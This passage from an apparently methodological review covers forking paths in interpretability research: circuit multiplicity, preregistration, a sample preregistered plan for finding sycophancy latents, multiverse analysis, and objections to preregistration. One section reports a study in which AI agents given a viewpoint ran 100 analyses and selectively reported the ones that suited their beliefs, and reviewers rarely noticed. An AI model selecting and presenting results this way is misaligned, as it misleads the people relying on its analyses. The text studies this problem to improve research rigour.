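As a simple check, they propose repeating the scoring with several random draws. The intraclass correlation should be at least 0.5, and the top latents from different draws should overlap at least twice as much as expected by chance. Passing this check doesn't show that the scores are accurate. Chen points out that a clue present in every version of a test adds no variation, so comparing versions can't reveal it.

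*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) studied a different kind of finding, a *circuit*, a set of connections inside a model that is supposed to produce a behaviour. The model was GPT-2 small and the task was indirect object identification, as in Khera's study. Mahale combined options for seven analysis choices, including the prompts, the way of switching off components and the measure of success, and took every option from a published implementation. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit, and a fixed rule turned each circuit into a short statement about where the behaviour is located and how many components it involves.

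Two randomly chosen analyses gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement, from 41% of the analyses, located the behaviour in the early layers, and the second most common, from 28%, located it in the late layers. Part of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared only the locations of equal-sized circuits, 27% of pairs still disagreed, compared with 38% for random circuits. The analyses had found something real, but where they found it depended partly on the settings. This result comes from one task in one small model and concerns circuits rather than latents, although researchers who ablate latents face several of the same choices.

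Steering experiments add choices about how to question the model and grade its answers. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) reports 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to move towards a number mentioned earlier. The versions differed in choices such as the model, the instructions, the question and the treatment of outliers. The measured effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. A researcher could have picked three models that all showed anchoring and presented them as evidence that the effect is general.

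### Fixing the criteria in advance

*Preregistration* means recording the hypotheses, methods and planned analyses in a time-stamped document before seeing the results. Its most important part is the *pre-specified criterion*, a rule for what will count as success or failure. It turns Gelman and Loken's third procedure, in which the choice of test depends on the data, into their second, in which the test is chosen in advance.

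Guo and colleagues set a fixed criterion for part of their study of interventions. When they removed several latents at once, the actual effect differed from the gradient's prediction. The criterion required interactions between latents to account for more than half of this difference in at least three of their four models. They reported that only Gemma 2 9B passed the one-half threshold. Without a fixed criterion, they could have presented the Gemma result as a discovery about larger models.

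Chen's study of label scores is a fuller example. Chen preregistered most of the main comparisons with decision rules and used a dagger to mark analyses chosen after seeing the data. One rule was for judging whether clues in the test texts distort the ranking of latents. Chen would report "harm" if the ranking followed the clues more closely than it followed scores on cleaner texts, with an uncertainty interval that excluded zero. The result did not meet this rule, so Chen reported that harm was "not shown", although a positive result would have strengthened the paper's criticism. Chen also preregistered a test of whether a small model trained on the flawed texts would keep at least half its score without seeing the labels, and reported that it did not.

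Chen also turned an unplanned finding into a planned test. The rule that identifies texts by the number of marked tokens in a run came from exploring the data, so its first score has a dagger. Chen then froze the rule and preregistered a test on 500 new latents, where the rule did almost as well.

A preregistered measure can be flawed. *Feature absorption* occurs when a general latent, such as one for animals, fails to activate on some relevant examples because a more specific latent activates instead. In *HiPACE* (2026), a study of this effect, the preregistered measure gave a correlation of 0.41 in the opposite direction to the prediction. The measure turned out to depend on how many latents were in a group. The researchers reported this failure, so readers can see that the successful measure was the second attempt. They developed the second measure on one part of the data and froze the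 procedure before scoring the rest.

### A plan for one behaviour

Suppose a researcher wants to find latents associated with sycophancy, here defined as agreeing with a user's false claim. The following one-page plan scores latents by AUC, where 0.5 is chance.

| Decision | Rule written in advance |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | The model agrees with a false factual claim instead of correcting it |
| Search | Use one named model, layer and dictionary. Collect prompts with false claims until the model has agreed with 500 and corrected 500. Average each latent's activation over the user's message and rank latents by AUC |
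| Candidates | Carry forward the top 20, whatever their labels |
| Held-out prompts | After the plan is public, a colleague writes prompts on new topics, until there are again 500 of each kind |
| Controls | Compare only prompts with the same topic and an equally confident user. Add 500 prompts with true claims that the model agrees with |
| Success | An AUC of at least 0.65 against both the corrected claims and the true claims, with permutation p-values of at most 0.0025 |
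| Failure | An AUC below 0.60 in either comparison. Any other result is inconclusive |
| Intervention | Subtract the direction of the most successful latent at one fixed strength on 500 further prompts with false claims. Do the same for 99 control latents that are active equally often, with vectors of the same length |
| Success of the intervention | Agreement falls by at least 10 percentage points, and at most four controls reduce it as much |
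| If nothing passes | Publish the scores of all 20 candidates and skip the intervention. Treat any further search as exploratory and test its results on new prompts |

The search uses only the user's message because a latent could otherwise succeed by activating on "You're right" in the model's answer. The first comparison excludes latents that detect false statements, since these should be equally active whether the model agrees with the user or corrects them. The second excludes latents that are active before any kind of agreement.

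With 1,000 prompts, an AUC of about 0.55 would give a p-value of 0.0025, the Bonferroni threshold for 20 candidates, so the minimum AUC of 0.65 is the stricter requirement. A latent with a true AUC of 0.70 in both comparisons would pass more than 99% of the time, and one with a true AUC of 0.60 would pass less than 1% of the time. If no latent passes, then probably none of the 20 candidates has a true AUC of 0.70 or more in both comparisons. Latents from another layer, or a combination of latents, might still do better.

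If at most four of the 99 controls succeed, the p-value is at most $(1+4)/(1+99) = 0.05$. Only one latent reaches this stage, so the p-value needs no further correction. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that even a successful intervention may not confirm the researcher's account of how the unmodified model produces the behaviour.

Because the language model's answers are part of the data, the researcher should also record how they will produce and grade those answers. In Vaccaro's template, the researcher reports the exact model version, full prompts, sampling settings, grading instructions and treatment of refusals, as well as how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. Trying 15 versions of a prompt is often a normal part of designing an experiment, but readers need to know about it if the final version is the one that gave the expected pattern.

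### Running every reasonable analysis

A plan commits the researcher to one combination of choices. In a *multiverse analysis*, the researcher instead runs every defensible combination and reports all the results. If 34 of the 36 analyses of a deception latent show a similar effect, the conclusion doesn't depend on the choice of layer or statistic. If only four do, readers can see which choices the conclusion depends on.

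The 36 analyses use the same prompts, so their results are not independent, and counting the significant ones is not a valid test. A permutation test can account for this dependence if the researcher repeats all 36 analyses after each shuffle of the behaviour labels. The p-value then comes from comparing the real median effect with the shuffled medians. The researcher has to choose the median or another summary beforehand, because this choice can also affect the result.

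Someone still has to decide which analyses are reasonable. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) warns that many poorly justified alternatives can hide a real effect, and that no multiverse is the "correct" one. If 18 of the 36 analyses read activations from the wrong token, their null results don't cast doubt on the other 18.

Even the summary of a well-designed multiverse analysis can mislead. When Mahale pooled circuits of all sizes, the discovered circuits seemed to disagree more than random ones (73% versus 68%), but at equal sizes they disagreed less. Large random circuits had made the random baseline look stable because they touch almost every component and all get the same description.

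Lists of analysts' choices are also incomplete. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) describes a study in which 29 teams analysed whether football referees give more red cards to players of colour. The estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, where 1 means no difference. In another study with many teams, the choices the organizers had identified explained only 2.6% of the variation in results.

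### When AI agents do the analysis

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, show how cheaply AI agents can explore such choices. They gave agents datasets on four disputed questions, including whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. They gave each agent a short statement of belief for one side of the debate and told it to analyse the data rigorously, but did not ask for a particular result. Each agent fitted 100 models and selected one to report. Each analysis took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68.

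Agents with opposing beliefs reached systematically different conclusions on all four questions. The two sides got nearly identical results in their first ten models, but then explored different alternatives and selected results that suited their beliefs. A smaller gap between the two sides remained on the immigration question even after Miao and colleagues shuffled the data to remove any real relationship.

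The final reports gave little sign of this, because a reviewer who sees one sensible analysis can't tell that it was chosen from 100. An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 137 of the 160 reports (86%), and a majority of human experts approved 31 of the 40 they checked.

Searches of latents are at least as easy to automate, because the prompts, model and dictionary are digital. At the same price, 36 agent analyses would cost about $60. *Agentic Path Maps* raises the same concern about AI-built multiverses, from which researchers could pick the result they want.

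The same agents can also help expose selection. Miao and colleagues propose the *m-value*, the probability that another plausible analysis would produce a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. They estimate it by having agents run and log many analyses. In the immigration study, 13.5% of analyses by human teams were among the most extreme 5%.

An m-value doesn't show whether an analysis is right. The best method may be unusual and so have a low m-value, and analyses that share a flaw can agree on a wrong result. For example, if every analysis uses the same step-by-step solutions, a latent for "wait" will look like a reasoning latent in most of them.

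ForkSCOPE extracts decisions from the code and reports of many analyses, including "silent" decisions that appear in the code but not in the report. In a search of latents, silent decisions might include a minimum activation frequency or a filter that removes long prompts.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) calls for outside checks of this kind across the field. It describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same behaviour. A third study found that both were partly right, but that differences in method made them impossible to compare. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform for replications, criticisms and negative results, shared guidelines, and a system that tracks which experiments each claim depends on. Their draft guidelines include testing on random or complete data instead of favourable examples,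 and checking whether a latent misses cases of the concept it supposedly represents. They have not yet shown that such a system would catch more errors than peer review.

### Objections to preregistration

Rubin (2020), in *Does Preregistration Improve the Credibility of Research Findings?*, argues that forking paths don't matter if the conclusion is conditional on the analysis performed. A researcher who tested layer 12 can interpret the p-value as referring to repetitions that always test layer 12, so it doesn't matter what they would have done with other data.

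This works if the choice of layer was unrelated to the result. Suppose instead that a researcher looks at the z-scores of two null latents, one in layer 12 and one in layer 20, and tests the latent with the larger score. If the scores are independent, the layer 12 score exceeds 1.64 in 5% of all samples, but in 9.75% of the samples where it is the larger score. A researcher who tests the layer 12 latent knows that the data belong to this second group, so 5% is the wrong error rate.

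Bi, Markovic and colleagues (2017) develop this into a general method in *Inferactive data analysis*. They agree that the p-value should be conditional, but they condition it on everything the analyst saw when choosing the test. In the example, this accounts for the choice between the layers. The method permits exploration as long as the analyst declares it, but each look at the data uses up some of the information, which reduces statistical power. The method is hard to apply when a researcher has read hundreds of activating texts and can't say exactly how they influenced the choice of test.

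Rubin also argues that separate claims need no correction. If a researcher tests 20 colours of jelly bean for a link with acne and makes a claim only about green ones, the p-value for green is valid without correction. By the same reasoning, someone could search a million latents and report each match at p < 0.05. Each p-value would be correct for its own latent, but nearly all the matches would be false if few latents were related to the behaviour.

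A stronger part of the objection is that readers need to know whether an analysis is good, not whether the researcher planned it. Rubin recommends clear reasons for each choice, public data and code, and checks of alternative analyses. Interpretability suits this approach because anyone can rerun a public model and dictionary. But even with public code, readers don't know which prompt sets a researcher tried and discarded unless the researcher discloses them.

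In *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, Maziarz argues that researchers can game even a perfect preregistration plan. Journals reward novel results, and results often depend on small details of the design, so researchers can preregister whichever design is likely to contradict the existing literature, which Maziarz calls "pre-hacking". According to research that Maziarz reviews, researchers also failed to report all their planned hypotheses for about half of preregistered psychology experiments, and many plans left out important details.

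Pre-hacking is especially easy with latents. In a clinical trial, the patients' results don't exist when the researchers register the plan, but a researcher with a public model and an existing set of prompts can run the whole study in an afternoon and then register a plan that is certain to succeed. A time stamp is therefore weak evidence unless some of the data are new. This is why, in the plan for sycophancy, a colleague writes the held-out prompts after the plan is public. The researcher then can't know the result in advance, but can still choose a behaviour or model that is likely to give a striking one. Replications with other models and definitions would help with that.

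Strict rules might also stifle a young field. Templeton and colleagues found many of their latents by browsing, and a researcher can't preregister a concept nobody has thought of. Lan and colleagues themselves think interpretability benefited from starting out free-form and flexible. They want minimal guidelines that the community can revise, and they warn against treating a completed checklist as proof that a study is correct.

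Researchers can keep this freedom if they separate two kinds of claim. An *exploratory* claim is that a latent looks promising, and it can come from any amount of browsing. A *confirmatory* claim is that the latent passed a test it could have failed. Rubin doubts this distinction is useful, partly because a researcher may see a result first and then find an older theory that predicts it. For Rubin, the evidence for a hypothesis must be independent of the result that tests it. By this standard, a claim about a latent is confirmatory if the prompts that test it played no part in forming it, regardless of when the researcher first had the idea. A paper can contain both kinds of claim, as Chen's does, and only the confirmatory ones need a plan.
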